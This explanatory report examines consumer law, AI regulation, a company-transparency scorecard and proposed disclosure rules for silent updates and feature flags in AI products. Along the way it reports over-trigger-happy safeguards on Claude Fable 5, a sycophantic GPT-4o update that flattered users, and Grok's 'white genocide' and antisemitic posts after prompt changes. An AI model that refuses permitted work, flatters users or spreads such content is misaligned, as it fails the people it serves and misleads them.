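In 2019, US senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, tried to close this gap with the DETOUR bill (Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction). It would have applied to online services with more than 100 million users. Their operators would have had to get each user's informed consent before sorting people into groups for "behavioral or psychological experiments", and to have an independent board review the experiments. They would also have had to tell users, at least every 90 days, about any experiments run on them to increase engagement or sales.

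The bill would not have helped the chatbot's subscribers, because the company has only a million of them. If the company were larger, whether the bill applied might have depended on what the company's test measured. A test that recorded whether people came back more often after short answers would fit the bill's definition better than one that recorded only computing costs. Legislators reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but no version became law.

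### Europe's right to notice

EU consumers have a more direct right. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers contracts under which a company supplies digital content or a digital service over a period of time. The company may always make changes that keep the service in line with the contract, such as repairing a fault. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader (2021)*, a law article, calls other changes "discretionary modifications". For these, the company must meet several conditions:

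- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The company tells the consumer about the change clearly.
- If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company tells her reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, what will change and when, and that she may end the contract.

The consumer then has 30 days from the notice or the change, whichever is later, to end the contract free of charge. She loses this right if the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract.

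Article 19 is not limited to changes that affect every customer, so the chatbot company would probably break it in at least two ways. Its terms allow changes "at any time" but give no reason, and the company told nobody about the change. The duty to inform applies even if the effect is minor, so the company could not avoid it by arguing that the shorter answers were nearly as good.

The company could have written a better contract. The directive's introduction mentions an increased number of users as a possible valid reason for a change, which might cover a shortage of computing power. The other examples are a new technical environment and "important operational reasons", so testing how people react to shorter answers fits less obviously.

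The right to leave depends on whether the change's negative effect is more than "minor", a threshold that works much like "material" in US law. The directive's introduction says courts should judge this objectively, by comparing the service with what is normal for its type. A subscriber's annoyance would therefore not be enough, but evidence that the short answers often left out necessary steps might be.

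If the company had announced the flag on the first day of the 42-day test, subscribers' right to leave would have expired after 30 days, before the test ended. If it had told them only at the end, they would have had 30 days from then. For subscribers it never told, the period arguably never ends, although they would first have to find out that they had the right.

Article 19 protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A lawyer who subscribes for her practice would usually have to rely on her contract, even though a wrong or incomplete answer could harm her far more than someone planning a holiday.

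### Updates that make a service worse

In 2024 the European Union added a rule to its list of commercial practices that are always unfair. Companies may not withhold from consumers "the fact that a software update will negatively impact" their use of a digital service. The rule is stricter than Article 19 because it has no exception for minor harm. Member states had to apply it from September 27, 2026.

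The introduction to the new law gives the example of a phone update that weakens the battery or slows the phone down. In a similar, well-known case, Apple released an iPhone update in January 2017 that slowed some phones with worn batteries to stop them from shutting down suddenly. It explained this publicly only in December, after a maker of benchmark software had published speed tests that suggested the slowdown. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay €25 million in France, where the consumer protection authority had found that it misled customers by omission, and $113 million to more than 30 US states, without admitting wrongdoing. Even if Apple had good technical reasons for slowing the phones, customers were harmed, because some bought a new phone when a new battery would have been enough.

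It is less clear whether the ban covers feature flags, because a flag lets a company change the service without sending anyone a new version of the program. The law defines a software update as either an update needed to keep a product in line with the contract or a "functionality update", and its introduction adds that the ban should apply to any update. A court would probably include a flag that makes answers worse if it considered the effect on consumers. If it instead relied on the ordinary meaning of "update", it might decide that an update is something a customer installs, although this would let a company avoid the ban by making the same change on its servers.

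The company might also say that it did not know the update "will" make the service worse, since it was running the test to find out. This defence is reasonable in the first days of an honest experiment, though it is weakened by the law's introduction, under which companies that develop an update are expected to have this information. It is much less convincing by the fifth week if the company's own data already show that subscribers who get short answers are asking the same questions again.

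### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the law that contains this list with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would keep the list of banned practices and also cover non-EU companies that target consumers in the EU. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet agreed to it.

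The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) finds that the main reason for making the rules directly applicable is enforcement, because the Commission can only enforce rules of that kind. It could then investigate some large cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, which would make a ban on hiding harmful updates much more expensive to ignore.

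The proposal's new rules would add less protection for the chatbot's subscribers. One prohibits online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A shorter answer belongs more to the service than to the interface, so the rule fits poorly unless the company also designs the screen to hide the limit. Another restricts personalised pricing, but only when a company uses profiles of people it knows with reasonable certainty to be minors or vulnerable, in a way that is likely to harm them. It would not cover price tests like Instacart's, which assigned customers at random.

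In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but doubt whether its scope is clear enough. They also leave open whether it would protect consumers well from personalised prices and AI agents.

### Laws written for AI

The EU AI Act's rules on "substantial modification" could cover some feature flags, mainly those in high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, a company must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a later change that the company did not plan for in this assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If the company makes one, it must assess the system again.

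Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many changes fall below this threshold but still affect how much people should rely on a system. A company can also include expected changes in the first assessment. US regulators similarly let manufacturers of medical software describe in advance what kinds of changes they expect to make and how they will test them. Regulators therefore learn about the changes, but doctors and patients may not.

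An ordinary chatbot subscription is not a high-risk system, so the flag in the example would not count as a substantial modification. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety rules.

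The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which include the models behind most chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation up to date for regulators and give certain information to companies that build products on the models. A flag that limits the length of answers might not change the model. Even if it did, the documentation would not go to subscribers. The Act also requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but companies need not say which version.

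California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes details such as the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Larger developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

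SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but the flag would almost certainly not qualify, because it does not change the model or make it more dangerous. The duty to list general restrictions is more relevant to limits like those on Claude Fable 5, though the law does not require a company to tell individual users when a restriction has affected their answers. SB 53 also covers models that a large developer reserves for its own staff. The developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but the public cannot see these summaries.

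### Apple's rule and the Fortnite flag

App stores have a broader rule than any of these laws. Apple's guidelines prohibit "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and require developers to describe every change in detail to the staff who review apps. Google has a similar rule for its store. Taken literally, Apple's rule would prohibit many ordinary feature flags, since a feature is dormant while its flag is off. In practice, Apple allows Facebook and Instagram in its store even though they have thousands of remote settings.

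The best-known case about this rule concerns Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. Apple required developers to sell digital goods in iPhone apps through its own payment system and took 30% of most sales. Epic wanted to challenge these terms in court. On August 3, 2020, it sent Apple a new version of Fortnite with Epic's own payment system built in but switched off, and did not tell the reviewers about it. Apple approved the app. On August 13, Epic changed a setting on its servers, and players saw a second way to pay that was 20% cheaper. Apple removed Fortnite from the store within hours, and Epic sued the same day.

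Epic did not deny breaking its contract with Apple, but argued that it did not have to follow Apple's payment rules because they broke competition law. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that defence and found Epic liable for breach of contract. She ordered it to pay Apple 30% of the $12.2 million it had collected through its own payment system up to the end of October 2020, or about $3.65 million, plus 30% of what it had collected since. An appeals court upheld the contract ruling in 2023. Epic won on a different point, with the judge ordering Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay.

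Epic routinely used remote changes, which it called hotfixes, for ordinary updates to the game. The judge objected to the concealment, telling Epic's lawyers at a 2020 hearing that the company had lied by omission. The case therefore shows that a company can be liable for hiding a flag, but Epic was liable to Apple rather than to players. Players had seen the new payment option, and many had saved money by using it.

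For the same reason, Apple's rule would not help the chatbot's subscribers much. They are not parties to the contract between Apple and the developer. Apple's reviewers also could not easily find a limit that the company applies on its own servers, and the rule does not cover people who use the chatbot on the web.

### How other facts would change the result

Small changes to the example can bring in a rule that did not apply before, or remove one that did:

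| Change to the example | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The company had advertised "our longest, most detailed answers" | The FTC has a much stronger case for deception |
| Tests show in week two that the answers are worse, and the company continues | The new EU rule on harmful updates is harder to escape, if a flag counts as an update |
| A setting lets subscribers restore long answers at no cost | EU consumers lose the right to leave under Article 19 but must still get notice |
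| A university runs the test with a federal grant | The Common Rule probably applies, so the researchers need ethics review and usually consent |
| The product ranks job applicants | The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply once they take effect |
| The subscriber is a law firm | EU consumer law does not apply, and the firm must rely on its contract |
| Only the company's employees get short answers | Consumer law does not apply |

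Unlike the outside auditors who try to detect undisclosed flags, the FTC can order a company to hand over documents, including records of which customers had a flag and what the company learned from the test. But it would need a reason to investigate, and a well-hidden flag produces few complaints. A private claimant can usually demand such records only after a lawsuit has begun, and must first describe a plausible wrong without them. Many companies' terms also require private arbitration and prohibit customers from suing as a group, which makes a claim over a few dollars hardly worth bringing.

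## Proposed disclosure rules, tested on real cases

The law covers few feature flags, so people learn about changes to AI products mostly from what companies choose to publish. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall used their Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much companies publish about these changes. They graded nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, which run models from several developers on their servers. Many of the rules that researchers and users have proposed would require every company to do something that one or two already do.

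### What AI companies disclose now

The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as a company's model names, its changelog (a dated list of changes), how much warning it gives before it retires a model, and whether its terms allow benchmarking. One researcher answered them all from public documents and ordinary use of the APIs, and linked every score to a source. A co-author then checked whether the sources supported the scores but did not grade the companies again, so another rater might have decided some borderline cases differently.

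The nine developers averaged 16.4 of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23. Meta had the fewest, with 8, though its API was available only in preview or by waiting list for part of the study, which left some questions unanswered. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, had a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI (62.9% against 62.2%) because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

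| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Give models versioned or dated names | 9 of 9 |
| Keep public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Document names that always refer to one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Have terms that leave outsiders free to run benchmarks | 3 of 9 |
| List which snapshot each alias currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Point out safety-related changes in release notes | 2 of 9 |
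| Name the exact snapshot they tested for safety | 1 of 9, in part |
| Let outsiders tie the model they are using to its safety tests | 0 of 9 |
| State which snapshot runs their chatbot | 0 of 7 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety tests but does not show that customers get the models tested. It gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers use names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI does not explain which name goes with which. Anthropic comes closest to showing that customers get the tested model, since it states that it tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards, and outsiders cannot confirm that the API serves the version Anthropic tested.

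Most release notes record new models and prices. Only three or four of the nine companies (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in how existing models behave. Of the seven companies with chatbots, only Mistral includes chatbot changes in its notes for developers.

A better changelog would give the name of the changed version, the date and the kinds of answers that may differ. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o failure comes close to this. Only two of the nine companies publish changes in a machine-readable format. Such a format is a good answer to the worry about overload, because a law firm could set its software to show only changes that affect long documents.

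The scorecard measures what companies publish, not how often they change their products. A company with a high score may make more changes than one with a low score, including many that nobody outside can see.

### Fixed names and moving names

A developer who wants a model that won't change can request a snapshot instead of an alias. OpenAI puts a date in the names of its snapshots, while Anthropic has used fixed names without dates since its Claude 4.6 models. Google warns Vertex AI customers that an automatically updated alias "always points to the latest stable model".

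DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A shop that built a customer-service program on that alias in May 2024 and never changed its code would have been using a model many versions newer by December 2025, with different strengths and mistakes. DeepSeek recorded the releases in its public notes, so these were not silent updates, but the shop would have learned of them only by reading the notes.

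Replicate, which hosts AI models, has the strictest versioning system that Abraham and Bucknall found. It identifies each deployed model by a content hash, a string of characters calculated from the model's files. Changing even one number in the files changes the hash. Old versions stay available under their hashes, so a researcher who tests a model today can write down the hash and request the identical model next year. She still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies. Still, the system shows that permanent versions are practical, at least for a host.

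Hosts can also change how a model behaves without changing its name. Microsoft's Azure service, unlike OpenAI's own API, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes how precisely it stores each model's numbers, so a customer comparing two hosts may be comparing a full-precision model with a compressed one.

Snapshots also expire. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, although Amazon Bedrock planned to keep it until September 10. A right to a fixed version therefore gives customers time to test a replacement, but only while someone keeps the old version running. It currently gives ordinary chatbot users nothing, because none of the seven companies tells them which snapshot they have.

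### Three triggers

Laws and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace these words with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- **Capability trigger.** The model's score on a set of benchmarks moves by more than a fixed amount, its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety questions, or it gains a dangerous ability it did not have before. The company must repeat its full safety evaluation.
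- **Drift trigger.** The model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts differ from its earlier answers by more than a set amount. The company must update its public documentation.
- **Component trigger.** The company changes a system prompt, classifier, search component, routing rule, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (the part that splits text into pieces for the model). The company must record the change in a log within a fixed period, whatever its effect.

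Anthropic's word limits of April 2026 would have set off the component trigger on the day they were released, because they changed Claude Code's system prompt. They would probably have set off the drift trigger too, since they were meant to make answers shorter. Abraham and Bucknall don't specify a threshold for a change in capability, so it is unclear whether the 3% drop on one evaluation would have counted as one.

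They also don't specify how long a company would have to make its log entry. Anthropic's word limits and the flattering GPT-4o each lasted a few days, so if companies had a week to log such changes, users might learn about them only after they had ended. Companies already record their flags, so they could easily publish most entries the same day.

The triggers are sensible because a company would not have to repeat months of safety tests after rewording a prompt, and customers would not have to read about every change. But companies would still face higher costs and more audits, and Abraham and Bucknall expect them to resist. The two point out that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already have to report changes and sometimes test again, without claiming that AI carries the same risks.

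Companies can also game any numerical threshold. If a company knows which 1,000 prompts will decide whether a model has drifted, it can keep those answers steady while the rest change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the prompts regularly or letting trusted outsiders use secret ones, but concede that neither would fully solve the problem. The component trigger is harder to game because it depends on what the company did, not on a score. However, outsiders can rarely see the company's records of what it did, so the company could leave an entry out.

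### Permission to check

Outsiders can look for missing entries by testing the models, but the terms of six of the nine companies may forbid it. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, despite its high score for openness. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to develop competing products, and a company could apply that restriction to benchmarks. In July 2025, Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

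Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a safe harbour that would legally protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set time. The protection would probably not have covered OpenAI, a direct competitor.

If the duty to notify required advance notice of an audit, a company could make sure that the auditor's account gets the best version of its product. Notice after the test would avoid this and still let the company dispute the results before publication.

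A safe harbour would do little harm to companies' legitimate interests, since a tester sees only answers that any paying customer could get. Unlike a disclosure rule, it also works without the company's cooperation. But a change that affects few users is statistically hard to detect, even for an auditor with permission to test, so the safe harbour can only supplement a duty to disclose.

### A threshold for telling users

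Ferrario and Hatherley's disclosure rule applies to changes that the law permits but that could mislead users who have learned to work with the old version.

The company first chooses the qualities that matter for its system, such as accuracy and the reliability of its warnings, and decides how to measure each one. It then divides the possible results into levels. In a simple example with only accuracy, the best level might begin at 0.90. A fall below that line is serious enough for the company to reassess the system or bring back the old version. A fall from 0.95 to 0.91 leaves the system in the best level, but users may still need to know. For changes within a level, the rule is

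```
if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, disclose the update
```

Here m(t₀) is the set of measurements taken when the system was first installed, and m(tᵢ) is the set of the same measurements taken after a later update. Δ is the distance between the two sets, which the company can calculate by adding up the differences. The threshold ε is the largest distance the company can leave unannounced.

Ferrario and Hatherley's example is the hospital system that advises doctors on stroke patients. They give no numbers, but plausible ones show how the rule would work:

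| Measurement | At installation | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| False alarms | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Patients over 75 whom the system would transfer | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Borderline patients whom it would transfer | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

The differences add up to 0.17, so if ε is 0.10, the supplier must tell the hospital. But if the supplier had measured only accuracy and false alarms, the total would have been 0.02, and doctors would not have learned that the system now treated older patients differently. The choice of measurements can therefore matter more than the threshold. A supplier that wanted to avoid notices could choose measurements that rarely change, so someone else should review the choice.

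In Ferrario and Hatherley's example, doctors would see the brief notice in the program they already have open, and could tap it to see which recommendations had changed, for whom and in which direction. The hospital's risk managers would get a summary, and the hospital would confirm that it had received the notice. If the supplier decided an update fell below the threshold, it would have to keep a record of that decision and answer for it later.

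Measuring from the original version prevents a company from avoiding a notice by splitting a large change into small ones. Suppose four updates each move the measurements by 0.03 in the same direction. The fourth version is 0.12 from the original, so it requires a notice.

This choice also means that every later update will probably be more than 0.10 from the original, even if it changes almost nothing. The hospital would then get a notice each time, which is the overload the rule was meant to prevent. Measuring from the new version after each notice would help. It would not suit everyone, since a doctor who joined last month has only known the latest version and one returning from a long absence remembers a much older one.

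The company can also give more weight to changes for the worse, but it should not ignore improvements, which matter to users like the lawyer who checked leases.

### Published system prompts

A system prompt is easier to disclose than a change to a model because it is text anyone can read. Companies would only have to publish it and keep the old versions.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began to do this after an embarrassment. On May 14, 2025, its chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X, for instance when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok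 kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for incidents around the clock.

The first test of the new policy came in July 2025, when Grok began posting antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed a prompt containing the words "You tell it like it is". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that these words did not appear in the published prompt history. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public record could differ from the prompt in use. Willison suggested that the company publish each new prompt automatically. This would also help expose unauthorised changes, since an employee who evades review is unlikely to publish the edit voluntarily.

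The public record was more useful for tracking the repairs. Willison could follow them edit by edit. For example, xAI instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction. A user who noticed that Grok had started to answer differently could have found the date and exact wording of the change.

As of June 2026, only two of nine large AI companies, xAI and Anthropic, published system prompts for their current products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai published none. xAI had last updated its collection in December 2025, and outsiders could not tell whether it had left its prompts unchanged since then or had stopped publishing them. Anthropic released one prompt in March 2024, and since August 2024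 it has published the prompts for its Claude apps and logged changes to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025). It leaves out tool descriptions, and the policy does not cover the API.

Companies may regard prompts as trade secrets or fear that publishing them will help people get around safety rules. The trade secret concern is weaker than it sounds, since outsiders regularly extract prompts from chatbots, and Anthropic and xAI have continued to compete after publishing theirs. The safety concern is stronger for the few lines that describe how a safeguard works, but a company could black out those lines while showing that they exist.

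The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a middle way. Companies provide the system prompt in a report to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may see prompts that customers do not. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed only its safety chapter, and Meta has declined, according to the Future of Life Institute. Reporting to regulators protects companies' secrets, but it doesn't tell users why the answers they get have changed, for example by becoming shorter.

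A published prompt can itself contain feature flags. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese copy of the prompts that xAI released, includes a template with conditions that amount to this:

```
if search is not disabled:
    you can search the web and posts on X
if memory is enabled:
    you can refer to earlier conversations
```

The template shows that Grok has memory in only some conversations, but not which ones or how the company decides.

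Some companies also publish a description of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec is about 28,000 words long and has a public version history. It already included explicit guidance against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Such a document gives critics a standard to hold the company to, but it doesn't change when the product stops following it.

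### Notices, opt-outs and lists of experiments

A changelog or published prompt helps people who look for it, but a notice in the product can also inform someone who does not suspect anything. Anthropic now shows a notice when Claude Fable 5's safeguards send a request to another model, and OpenAI shows one for additional safety checks on GPT-5.6.

Visible safeguards also attract criticism that can improve them. Goldman reports that in June 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, wrote that Fable 5's safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

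People don't always act on notices. Most Claude Code users kept the lower reasoning effort that Anthropic had announced in the program. Some may have preferred the faster answers, and others may have dismissed the message without reading it.

An opt-out from experiments would give users similar control. The customer who found the plan-mode test, posting as ramoz, wrote, "I wish I could opt out." He did not think A/B tests were wrong in themselves, but objected that Anthropic was treating a professional tool like a consumer app.

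An opt-out can spoil an experiment, as companies may object, if people use it partway through. Suppose 1,000 users get shorter plans, and 800 of them are satisfied. If 150 of the 200 dissatisfied users leave the test, 800 of the remaining 850 are satisfied, and approval appears to be 94% instead of 80%. This distortion does not occur if people opt out of all tests in advance, because the company then assigns groups at random from those who remain. The results will describe only people willing to be tested, who may differ from the rest, but the comparison between the groups will be fair.

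A company that cannot offer an opt-out could still publish a list of its experiments, with the dates, the share of users affected and the part of the product being changed in each. Willison could have used such a list to check whether Anthropic's subscription test was still running.

Some tests would not work if the company described them exactly. If shoppers knew that a website was trying out three prices, many would look for the lowest. For such tests, the company could list only the subject and end date, and publish the rest afterwards. It could do the same when a full description might reveal an unreleased product to competitors.

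The reforms that Anthropic and OpenAI announced after their failures included neither an opt-out nor a public list. OpenAI's planned trial phase for volunteers would protect other users only if it replaced a hidden test, rather than being followed by one.

### The rules applied to four cases

The table shows what outsiders would have learned under each rule, and when. It assumes that companies follow the rules honestly.

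| Rule | Staff-only instructions in Claude Code | Plan-mode cap | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of changed components | Nothing, because the customers' version had not changed | Anyone could read that planning instructions had changed, by the deadline for log entries | Anyone could read about the emergency prompt change of April 27, but not the new model | Nothing at launch, because the limits were there from the first day |
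| Threshold rule or drift trigger | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing, if the company averaged its measurements over all users | Users would get a notice at release, if the tests measured flattery | Nothing, because there was no earlier version to compare |
| Fixed snapshots | Nothing | Nothing, because the model was the same | Users could have kept the March version, if ChatGPT had offered it | Nothing, because the model's name was the same |
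| Published prompts, in all versions | Anyone could compare the two prompts once employees had theirs | Anyone could read the variants from the first day, but not who had them | Anyone could read the emergency change | Anyone could see limits made by changing the prompt, but not those made inside the model |
| Notice to affected users | Nothing for customers | Each affected user would know when the test began | Every user would know on first using the new model | The user would know when she got a limited answer |
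| List of experiments | Anyone could read about the trial, if the list covered employees | Anyone could read about the test from the start, or afterwards if notice would spoil it | Anyone could read that some users were trying new models before April 24 | Nothing, because this was not an experiment |

Rules about changes made after release did not apply to Fable 5's limits, which were present at release. Only a notice shown with the answer would have told a user that the limits affected her, and Anthropic soon adopted such notices.

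Of these cases, the GPT-4o update would have been the easiest to announce but one of the hardest to describe. On April 25, OpenAI could have listed every change it knew about without mentioning sycophancy, because it had no test for it. Disclosure would have helped most a little later, when users who knew the model was new could have connected its sudden praise with the update. By April 27, OpenAI also knew enough to warn people, so a good rule would require companies to correct a notice when they learn more. OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy, which would make a future threshold rule more useful.

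For the plan-mode cap, publishing the prompt would have given the most detail, but a notice would have been more useful to the people affected. Anthropic could have done either without stopping the test. A user who knew her plans were limited to 40 lines could have asked for the missing reasons before approving a plan.

Hardly any of the rules cover the staff-only instructions. Customers lost nothing they already had, so a rule about change has no earlier version to compare against. Someone would have to compare the employees' and customers' versions from the same day.

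### Two users at the same moment

Ferrario and Hatherley recognise this problem in a footnote but deal only with change over time. Their formula, however, works for any two sets of measurements, so a company could use it to compare groups:

```
if Δ(m(group A), m(group B)) > ε, disclose the difference
```

The company would have to measure each group separately. Suppose a flag lowers the success rate from 80% to 60% for 2% of users. The average over all users falls only to 79.6%, a drop too small for any sensible threshold to catch, but a direct comparison of the two groups shows a 20-point difference.

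Applied to staff, the rule would require Anthropic to tell customers if its employees' version was much better at reporting failed tests. It would also cover every short trial of an unfinished feature, which would be excessive. If a company had to disclose only differences that lasted longer than, say, three months, it could test new instructions privately but could not keep a lasting advantage secret. A company might restart a trial under a new name just before the limit, so the three months would have to count how long the difference had existed, even across separate trials.

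Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger adapts more easily to feature flags. Turning on a flag for 5% of users changes a component for those users, and the company could log it like any other change. But the proposal does not require the company to tell people which group they are in. A customer who read the log entry would know she had a 5% chance of being affected, but would have no way to find out whether she was.

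One question on the scorecard is whether an API returns a version identifier with each answer. A company could extend this to the whole product by showing each user a short code for their combination of model, prompt, effort setting and active flags. The code need not reveal what any flag does, so it would protect most trade secrets and rarely spoil an experiment. A company investigating suspected misuse could omit any related safeguard from the code until the investigation ended.

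Such codes would make it much easier for customers to compare their experiences. Two lawyers with different codes would know that one's good results don't mean the other can stop checking.
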